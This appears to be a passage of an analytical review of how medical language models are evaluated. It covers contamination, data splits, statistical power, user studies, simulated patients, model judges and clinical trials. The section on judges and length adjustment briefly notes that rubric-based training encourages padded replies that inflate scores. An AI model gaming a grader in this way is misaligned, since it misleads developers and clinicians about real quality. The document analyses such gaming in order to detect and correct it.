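A stricter threshold wouldn't make the test cases independent of the training. A typical ResidencyRL test case has about 600 training cases with the same complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them all. If a recently started drug is usually the cause in Gemini's cases that mention one, the trained model can learn to attribute symptoms to new drugs and will be right more often in the test than in a clinic. It can learn this from thousands of cases that look nothing like the test case. Good results on new cases from the same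 generator can show that the model hasn't just memorised old ones, but they may still reflect familiarity with the generator's patterns rather than medical skill.

### Splitting by patient, hospital, date or diagnosis

With real records, leakage often comes from how developers divide the data. Suppose each patient has three visits and a program randomly assigns 80% of visits to training. For any visit in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the patient's other two visits is in the training set. The model could then identify the patient and reproduce a diagnosis from an earlier note.

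Models do retain details from their training data that would identify a patient. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, models fine-tuned on 10,000 clinical records reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information.

Putting all of a patient's records on one side solves this problem but leaves others.

| Split by | What the model can no longer rely on | What can still help it |
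|---|---|---|
| Visit, at random | The exact record | The same patient's other visits |
| Patient | Recognising the patient | The hospital's wording, routine tests and common diagnoses |
| Hospital | One hospital's habits | Cases from the test hospital that are already online |
| Date | Cases written after its training ended | Returning patients and unchanged local habits |
| Diagnosis | A short list of likely answers | The format of the cases and how their patients respond |

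Developers can combine these splits, for example by testing on later patients from a new hospital. KlinikeBench's training experiment came close to a split by diagnosis, since most of its test diagnoses were absent from training, but the same project wrote both the training and test cases.

#### What newer cases show

Splitting test cases by date is now the usual way to look for contamination, but a lower score on newer cases has several possible causes. For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and tested 38 models. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on cases posted after their knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. The largest drop was 3.99%.

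Yan and colleagues present this loss as a sign of widespread contamination. In their follow-up, letting the models look up medical references recovered much of it, which suggests that outdated knowledge was more important. References can supply missing information about current treatment, but they do little to make up for not having memorised a particular case.

In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop on questions made from published case reports. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older reports and nearly 10 points lower on reports published after its cutoff. They attribute the drop to both contamination and outdated knowledge, which the comparison can't separate. Newer reports might also be harder.

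#### Sealed tests

The organisers of a sealed test keep the answers, or the whole test, to themselves and score submissions. This is the strongest protection against training on the test, but it's less convenient for researchers. For instance, the answers to MedMCQA's official test are sealed, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used 1,000 questions from its validation set, whose answers are public. Earlier researchers had done the same.

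A sealed test can also become less reliable with repeated use, because each submission returns a score and a team that submits many times can choose the version that happens to do best. When a model runs on its developer's servers, each test also sends the questions to those servers. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping questions private, introducing new ones on a published schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions released after a model's training cutoff.

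### What altered questions show

Researchers can change a test question and check whether the model still gets it right, instead of searching for the question in the training data. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of 100 questions. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered both versions.

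| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's text and table disagree about which of the three models in the third row had which result.)

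Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than on reasoning, since the medicine in the questions hadn't changed. But the altered questions set a different task. A model can answer the original questions by picking the option that fits best, while in the altered version it has to reject every specific option, including one that seems nearly right, with no correct answer to compare it with. A doctor who had never seen the questions might do worse on the altered ones too.

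The differences between models also fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. MedQA could have been in their training data as easily as in the other models', so exposure alone doesn't explain their smaller drops.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions altogether. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Some of that loss is unrelated to memorization or medical ability. For example, one MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, which has many correct answers without the options.

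MedGemma 4B and 27B, which Google had trained specifically for medicine, had the largest losses, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. They could rebuild only 15% to 18% of the exam questions from their options, fewer than the best general models, which is evidence against the idea that medical training had made them memorise the questions. On MedBullets, a newer set of questions, MedGemma 4B's loss was close to average. Practice with multiple-choice exams may have made the MedGemma models better at using the options without teaching them particular questions.

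To show memorisation, researchers need to write new questions that the model can't have seen, match them in difficulty to the published ones, and alter both sets in the same way. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points on the published questions and by 26 on the new ones. The alteration accounts for about 26 points, leaving at most 4 for memorisation. A drop is also stronger evidence of memorisation if the change shouldn't make a question harder, such as a new name for the patient or a different order of options.

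New questions can help detect leakage even when the published ones are not altered. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compares published questions with new ones written by experts and finds no detectable difference in accuracy. But the models answered nearly all the questions correctly, so memorization could have raised their scores on the published ones only slightly.

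### How many cases a comparison needs

A test with no leaks can still be too small to measure a gain. On AgentClinic's 200 hospital cases, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0% with ResidencyRL training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study that gave each model its own random set of cases would need this many per model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

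Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (*power*). The result is 7.85 × (0.249 + 0.240) / 0.065², or about 900 cases per model. With 200 cases per model, the chance of detecting the difference would be about 26%.

Liévin and colleagues did better than that by running both models on the same 200 cases. This *pairing* removes much of the noise that comes from some cases being harder than others. Cases that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better, so the test uses only the cases where their results differ and checks whether the trained model won significantly more of those than it lost.

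The trained model got 13 more cases right overall. The published p-value of 0.079 fits a result in which it gained 30 cases and lost 17, so the models differed on 47 of the 200 (23.5%). The number of cases needed with pairing is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

where s is the share of cases on which the models' results differ and d is the difference in accuracy. With s = 0.235 and d = 0.065, this gives about 430 cases, each run with both models. Pairing helps because a model and its trained version tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. If their results had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 49% of cases, and the formula would again give about 900.

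Even with pairing, AgentClinic had fewer than half the cases it needed. If the true gain was 6.5 points, the chance of a statistically significant result was a little under 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 13 points, so the result is compatible with both almost no benefit from training and a large one.

Small tests also exaggerate the gains that reach significance. With 200 paired cases and the same rate of differing results, a gain must be about 7 points or more to be significant. A true gain of 4 points reaches significance only when chance makes it look nearly twice as large. Readers who see only the significant results of small studies will therefore expect too much from the training.

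Counting visits or conversations instead of patients can make a test look larger than it is. AMIE's multi-visit test has 360 visits but only 120 simulated patients. If results from the same patient's visits have a correlation of 0.5, the 360 visits give only as much information as 180 visits from different patients. Liévin and colleagues allowed for this by treating each patient, not each visit, as the unit when they calculated confidence intervals.

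## What a held-out clinical test leaves out

A test can be free of leaks and large enough to measure a gain, yet still measure something other than good care. Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as depression, which no instrument can measure directly, and some medical AI researchers use their terms. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the ability it is named after, and *predictive validity* is how well it predicts results outside the test.

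Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, use the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s, to explain two checks: whether a test covers what it is meant to measure, and whether its results predict later outcomes. One researcher compared the questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression at the time and found that it covered six well and two partly, and left out agitation. Other researchers checked whether answers to its question about suicide predicted later attempts. Medical benchmarks could go through the same checks. A test of history-taking in which every patient volunteers everything would fail the first check, even if its developers had kept it out of the training data.

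### Exam scores and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tried this on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, using records from a large academic medical centre. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one to ten patients whose doctors' plans included the same drug or diagnosis. Seven models then answered the exam questions and made the corresponding decisions from the patients' notes.

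The last column below is calculated from the published figures and is approximate.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases, matching question right | Real cases, matching question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
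| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues compare the third and fourth columns, find little difference, and conclude that a right answer on MedQA is a weak predictor of performance on real cases. That comparison understates the connection, because the figure for all cases includes the ones whose matching question the model got right. A comparison with the last column shows that a right answer is quite informative for most of the models. PMY MedLlama handled 45% of the real cases when it got the matching question right and about 9% when it got it wrong.

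MedQA was much worse at predicting which model would do better on real cases. Llama 3 had the second-lowest exam score and the highest score on real cases, and across the seven models the correlation between the two scores is about zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.2. This failure matters more for judging training, because a developer wants to rank a trained model against its base model. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and two patients who share a drug may have little else in common.

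Differences in content may explain some of the mismatch. MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and less on treatment than the hospital notes do, and its case descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts. Real notes include much that is irrelevant to the decision.

Newer tests have similar problems. *InclusionMed*, an index of medical benchmarks, ran HealthBench on eight current models, from leading commercial systems to an open one with 27 billion parameters. It dropped HealthBench from the index because the standard deviation of the models' scores was 4 points or less. Developers can't learn much about which model is better from a test that hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

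The index also has scores from two tests of clinical skill. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark, grades written replies to clinicians. PhysicianBench gives a model a doctor's instructions and a simulated records system, where it has to look up information, place orders and document what it did. GPT-6 Astra had the highest clinical decision-making score on HealthBench Professional, at 63.6, but completed 46% of the PhysicianBench cases. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.5 and completed 62%. Across the index's ten best models, the correlation between these two measures is −0.04.

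That figure exaggerates the mismatch, because the ten models qualified through an overall score that includes both tests, so a model weak on one had to be strong on something else. The two tests also require different things. Still, "clinical skill" is evidently too broad a name for what either test measures.

### When people use the model

The most direct evidence that test scores can fail to predict results with users comes from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario, such as one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema.

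Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups did this with a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

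Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
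| Participant picks it at the end | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group having 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

#### Where the information was lost

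On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone and 69% of the time in conversation, partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. These participants had the full scenario in writing, which a patient at home doesn't have.

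The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, barely better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

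Only about half of the relevant conditions that came up in conversation reached the participants' answers. If better questioning raised the models' share from 69% to 95% and people used the advice as before, their own success rate would rise from about 34% to about 47%, a gain of roughly 13 points compared with the models' 26. Teaching a model to question patients, as ResidencyRL did, helps with the first loss. To reduce the second, the model would have to commit to fewer possibilities or explain more clearly which one matters.

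None of the three models had been trained for consultations, and all are now old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer or specially trained models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Their study can't settle this because it compared people with and without a model, rather than a model before and after clinical training. The scenarios also mostly involved common conditions, for which an internet search may already work well.

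#### What the benchmark forecast

Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, perhaps partly because nobody has to act on the answer to an exam question.

### Simulated users and real ones

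A test with simulated patients should come closer to real use, because the chatbot at least has to hold a conversation. To test this, Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated participant received the scenario, consulted the chatbot and answered the same two questions. They ran this ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot.

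The simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did when working alone (56.3% on average). They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated users chose correctly or all ten wrongly, while real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

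The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, the slope relating human to simulated accuracy on the course of action was 0.33 ± 0.25. If simulated users did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did about 10 points better. The slopes for the other two chatbots were 0.31 and 0.20, with margins that include zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, and the margin for Command R+ includes slopes as high as 0.5.

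These results apply to one fairly simple simulator, whose simulated users received the facts and a general instruction to seek help. ResidencyRL's patients hold back background information, which should make them more like the people who sent incomplete first messages. The similarity doesn't extend to how they use advice, because ResidencyRL's consultations end before the patient has to decide anything.

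The comparison also doesn't test the assumption that training with simulated patients relies on. A simulator could be wrong about which cases people find hard and still rank two models correctly. Testing the assumption would require running the base and trained models with both simulated and real users, then comparing the gain with simulated users to the gain with real ones.

#### Length, emotion and language

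Bean and colleagues measured what people left out, but their design gives little information about other differences between simulated and real patients.

The length of a simulated patient's messages is largely a design decision. ResidencyRL, for example, limits them to about 50 words. A model trained on short replies has had little practice at finding the most important complaint if a real patient writes three paragraphs that mix several.

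Emotion was missing from the human side of the comparison too. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the study leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Fear might make Wendi mention more symptoms, or make her stop reading after the first line. The study can't show which, so its results don't measure how frightened patients behave.

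Everyone in the study spoke English, and 93% of the 1,034 benchmark tasks in the InclusionMed index are in English. Of the 338 tasks set in an identifiable country, 318 are set in the United States. A model can therefore raise its overall score on the index without getting better at understanding a patient who describes chest pain in a second language.

### How far judges agree with doctors

Developers usually defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other, which they did 77.5% of the time on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Suppose each criterion has a correct verdict and each doctor finds it independently with the same probability, q. Then:

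agreement between two doctors = q² + (1 − q)²

If two doctors agree 77.5% of the time, then q, the chance that each is right, is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore agree with any one doctor about 87% of the time, and a judge that agrees 77.5% of the time is only as reliable as a single doctor. Some real disagreements have no correct answer, but the calculation shows why matching the rate at which doctors agree with each other is a modest standard.

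Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If answers meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that passes everything will be right 80% of the time. Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on passes and fails and averages the two. That judge would score 89% on passes and 0% on fails, for an average of 44%.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the three leading models on the evaluation panel had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 against human graders in medicine and science, which is within the range at which human graders agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, so this measure barely distinguishes it from much more capable models.

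The direction of a judge's errors also matters. The team had candidate judges grade a small model's answers to 1,000 medical prompts and compared their verdicts with those of the panel's majority.

| Judge | Agrees with panel | Gives credit the panel refuses | Refuses credit the panel gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
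| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Grading errors in both directions partly cancel out over hundreds of conversations. Almost all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors favoured the answer, so more cases wouldn't correct the bias. A model of this name was also ORBIT's training judge. Without GPT-4.1's final test, a developer relying on that judge's marks would probably have overestimated how good the answers were.

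### Advice and outcomes

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* defines progress in health as responses that are accurate, understandable and based on good judgement, including helping people understand when to seek care. The company measures this with HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. These criteria are sensible, but they all describe the response itself.

Wendi's rubric gives full credit for telling her to go to an emergency department, whether or not she goes. A longer answer could therefore score higher even if it made her less likely to go. A model that sends everyone to hospital could also do well on a rubric full of warning signs, while filling emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots made people judge their situation more urgent, but they recommend watching for this as more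 people use such systems.

Partial credit can also hide incomplete care. PhysicianBench breaks its 100 cases into 670 checkpoints and counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint in that case. The ten best models in the InclusionMed index passed about 86% of the checkpoints on average but completed only about 50% of the cases. Adding up points would give a score closer to 86%, but the completion rate is more relevant to a patient whose doctor chose the right drug and never entered the order.

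Medical reasoning accounted for about half of the failures, largely because it had the most checkpoints. Carrying out actions had the highest median failure rate, at 17.4%, compared with 12.8% for reasoning. HealthBench grades written replies, so it would not detect a model that gives the right advice and then places the wrong order. PhysicianBench is closer to practice, but it still checks the patient's record rather than the patient.

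### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 to address some of these problems. It has 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors wrote the conversations, which cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research. It also reports that in about a third of them the doctors were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models (red teaming), and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

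Doctors who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and access to the web, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. This result is more impressive because the conversations were chosen to be difficult, and doctors had written many of them to make models fail. But the chat format may favour the model here, as it may on HealthBench, so the 15-point difference is better evidence about written replies than about medical judgement. The difference also reflects the whole product, not just the model.

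#### The length adjustment

HealthBench Professional adjusts each score for the length of the reply, because longer replies tend to score higher. In the InclusionMed team's run, every model answered each conversation eight times, and GPT-5.4 graded all 4,200 replies. The team adjusted each grade before averaging and limited only the final average to the range from 0 to 100. If one reply scores −20 and another 80, the average is 30. Raising the −20 to zero first would give 40 and hide some of the harm in the bad reply.

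Suppose the length adjustment took off 2 points for every extra 1,000 characters. A model that gained 10 points by growing its replies from 2,000 to 6,000 characters would keep only 2 of them. That is useful protection against the padding that rubric training encourages. But a flat length penalty treats padding the same as the necessary detail in a long discharge letter, and it doesn't penalise a short reply that puts the urgent instruction last. Publishing the base and trained models' scores with and without the adjustment would show how much of a gain came from writing more.

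#### Scores in late 2026

According to the AI software company Vellum, the length-adjusted scores at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were 63.4 for Astra, 60.5 for OpenAI's Sol, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for the later Fable 5.1. In an independent run, the InclusionMed team also found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 in all five types of clinical work that it distinguished. Fable 5.1's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it knows less medicine than Fable 5, because writing longer answers can by itself lower a model's adjusted score.

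Overall scores in the low 60s hide large differences between kinds of task. Among the ten best models in the InclusionMed index, scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5 on safety and ethics and from 23.0 to 70.2 in psychiatry. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored lowest on safety and ethics but scored 59.5 on medical understanding, close to the median.

All ten models did best on patient communication, with a median of 69.1. The conversations are with clinicians, though, so the score doesn't measure how the models would talk with patients and doesn't offset the results of Bean and colleagues. It also comes from at most 32 cases. When the team grouped rubric criteria by what they assessed, gathering and clarifying information had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%, and was the weakest group for seven of the ten models. This seems to be the skill that people in the *Nature Medicine* study most needed from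 their chatbot.

#### Do real conversations narrow the gap?

If a model is meant for clinicians, a test made of clinicians' questions probably resembles its real use more closely than an exam does. Because the questions come from the same profession as the model's future users, they are more likely to include the abbreviations, half-finished notes and awkward requests that exam writers leave out. This closer match in content doesn't establish that higher scores predict better decisions, which would take a study of clinicians working with different models.

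Benchmarks still cover patients' use of these models about as poorly as before. The InclusionMed index has no benchmark designed mainly for patients and the public, and only 79 of the 388 benchmarks its team considered involve several rounds of interaction. HealthBench Professional, like HealthBench, tests a single reply to a fixed conversation.

#### What selecting hard cases does to the score

Choosing hard conversations makes a test better at separating strong models, but the score no longer estimates how well a model does in ordinary use. Suppose 10% of clinicians' conversations are hard, and a model scores 40 on those and 80 on the rest. Its average in practice would be 76. If the test raises the share of hard conversations to 35%, the model's score falls to 66.

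Training gains can change even more. If training adds 20 points on the hard conversations and subtracts 2 on the ordinary ones, the test score rises by 5.7 points but the average in practice rises by only 0.2. The developer would report a clear improvement that most clinicians would never notice, and the ordinary conversations, nine in ten of the total, would be slightly worse. A developer might still reasonably accept this trade, because the hard conversations may be the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

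When developers select hard cases by keeping the conversations that earlier models failed, some of a later model's apparent progress could be due to chance. If a model gives a good reply half the time by chance, and a developer keeps only the conversations where it failed, a second run will succeed on about half of them without any training. Running the base model again on the final set removes most of this effect from a before-and-after comparison. Reporting results for hard and ordinary conversations separately would also let a hospital weight them by its own mix of work.

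## What studies with real patients show

A study with patients can show whether a system helps them. To show that the system's training helped, researchers would have to give some patients the trained model and others its base model, in the same clinic and with the same staff. Trials usually compare a system with ordinary care or a waiting list, so their results also include the effects of the base model's existing abilities, the prompts, and the staff who run the system.

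Four randomised trials compared people whose care included an AI system with people whose care didn't.

| System | How developers adapted the model | Comparison group | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA, which interviews hospital patients before they see a specialist | Prompts and surrounding software | Specialist visit without PreA | 2,069 |
| AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes for errors in Kenyan clinics | Prompts | Clinicians without AI Consult | 9,347 |
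| A chatbot at hospital reception desks in China | Fine-tuning on recorded conversations, and local information in the prompt | Nurses alone | 2,164 |
| Therabot, a therapy chatbot | Fine-tuning on therapy dialogues written by experts | Waiting list | 210 |

Only the reception chatbot and Therabot had clinical training, and neither trial had a group that used the same model without it.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

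In the 2024 study with patient actors, specialists rated Google's AMIE above primary care physicians on most measures. That version had been fine-tuned on recorded and simulated consultations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients in 2025, but used a different system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". Prompts guided it through five phases, from introductions to a discussion of possible diagnoses. The study therefore can't show whether the fine-tuned version's success with actors would carry over to patients. Halfway through, the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so the results combine two base models.

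The patients had urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched each chat on a shared screen, ready to stop it, and corrected any mistakes with the patient afterwards. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and a summary.

Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study also excluded children, pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English, and anyone who had only a phone to chat on. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the eligible patients, 140 agreed to take part, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those then saw their doctor. About half of the participants were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60.

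Supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. None of the patients needed to go to an emergency department, so the study didn't test the decision that matters most for someone like Wendi.

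AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Three physicians established the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinicians' judgement. The treating doctor may have read AMIE's list before making that judgement, which would make AMIE look more accurate. For the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high.

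Physicians who rated the diagnoses and plans blind found no significant difference between AMIE and the treating doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and consult the medical record, and most also had AMIE's transcript. The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases).

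AMIE's clear lead over physicians in the actor study did not reappear with real patients. Some of that lead probably came from the text format, because physicians in the actor study had to type to their patients, while the doctors in the real-patient study worked as they normally do.

Real patients also gave AMIE's conversations lower ratings than actors had given in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy, or that it would keep their information confidential. Physicians gave higher ratings than patients on all four measures that both groups rated, including empathy. Blinded clinicians' ratings, the third level of transfer, may therefore overstate how good a conversation feels to the patient.

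Google's Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study can't support quantitative claims about AMIE's benefit because it had no controlled comparison. It mainly shows that a supervised chat before an appointment is workable for patients like those in the study.

### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

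Tao and colleagues tested the version of PreA without extra tuning in their trial, after experts had rated the version tuned on local consultations much lower in simulation. The patients were seeing 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A third of them used PreA alone, a third used it with help from staff, and a third, the control group, didn't use it. Staff help made no significant difference to the main results.

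Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, 28.7% less than the control group's 4.41 minutes. Specialists took 0.25 minutes to read PreA's report, compared with 0.07 for the control report. Including reading time, PreA saved specialists about 1.1 minutes per patient, or 24%.

Basu argues that the trial partly moved work from doctors to patients, who spent about 3.5 minutes with PreA. Patients did take on some of the effort, but this probably did not make their visits longer, because researchers recruited them in waiting rooms, and the participating doctors' patients waited 34 minutes on average.

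Specialists' ratings of how much the report helped coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5. The control report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have been more useful. Basu also makes this point and adds that both the doctors and the patients knew whether a patient had used PreA. A control group that filled in a short questionnaire or talked to GPT-4o mini with a simple prompt would have shown how much of the benefit depended on PreA's design.

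PreA's reports were of similar quality in the simulation and in the trial with real patients, as rated by the same expert panel on the same five-point scale.

| Mean rating of PreA's reports | Simulated patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 4.73 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| Ordering tests | 4.23 | 4.55 |

The ratings for real patients leave out the cases in which the report disagreed with the doctor's notes (2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the category), and those may be the cases where PreA was wrong. A high rating also doesn't establish that the diagnosis was correct. The trial didn't measure diagnostic accuracy against an independent standard, or what happened to patients afterwards.

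Tao and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had received a PreA report from those of doctors who hadn't, but it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's conclusions. The result also suggests that PreA made consultations faster without changing doctors' decisions much.

#### The same lesson with virtual and real patients

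In a trial of another chatbot, P&P Care, some of the same researchers made a rare comparison between a gain with simulated patients and the same gain with real people. P&P Care also uses GPT-4o mini without further training. Li and colleagues gave about half of their 2,113 participants short video lessons on how to talk to the chatbot, then used the conversations to rate how well people understood their health needs.

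The lessons raised this score by 1.25 points with virtual patients but by only 0.61 with real people. The score for how well the consultation's length suited the user also rose less with real people, by 0.45 points compared with 1.03. A simulated patient presumably follows a lesson more reliably than a person who has just watched a 30-second video.

The lessons trained people to use the chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of how much a gain from training a model would shrink in real practice. But it shows that a simulation can correctly predict the direction of an effect while doubling its apparent size.

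### A reception chatbot trained on recorded conversations

An older trial comes closer to isolating the effect of fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model*, recorded 35,418 exchanges at ten hospital reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen. Most patients asked where to go, which department to see or how to get a document, but about a fifth of the questions concerned health, such as how to take aspirin.

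The team fine-tuned a model on cleaned-up examples from these recordings and condensed the nurses' answers into local information for its prompt, such as the floor where the laboratory is. Before the trial, they removed the fine-tuning and the local information one at a time and compared the results on 7,084 recorded questions. The table shows mean ratings out of 5.

| Who answered | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Readability | Satisfaction |
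|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chatbot | 4.18 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| Chatbot without fine-tuning | 4.08 | 3.57 | 2.96 | 3.75 |
| Chatbot without local information | 1.98 | 2.44 | 3.46 | 2.42 |
| Nurses | 3.96 | 3.40 | 3.46 | 3.32 |

Fine-tuning made the answers easier to read and somewhat more complete. It barely affected their accuracy, which depended on the local information. The full chatbot scored 0.50 points higher than the nurses on satisfaction, and would still have scored 0.43 points higher without fine-tuning.

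The recordings were therefore more useful as a source of facts than as examples to imitate. When the team replaced the information from the recordings with the hospital's handbook, accuracy fell from 4.18 to 2.74. The nurses' answers evidently contained practical details that the handbook lacked.

In the randomised trial, patients talked to the chatbot and a nurse stepped in when its reply looked doubtful. Satisfaction was 3.91, compared with 3.39 for nurses alone, and this 0.52-point lead is almost the same as in the earlier test. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of conversations, compared with 14.4% for nurses alone. Factual accuracy and safety were about equal.

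The earlier test predicted the trial's satisfaction result well, probably because the test's questions came from real patients at reception desks. A question about where to have blood taken also has a short answer that someone can check. Tests of diagnosis on simulated patients lack both real patients' questions and short, checkable answers.

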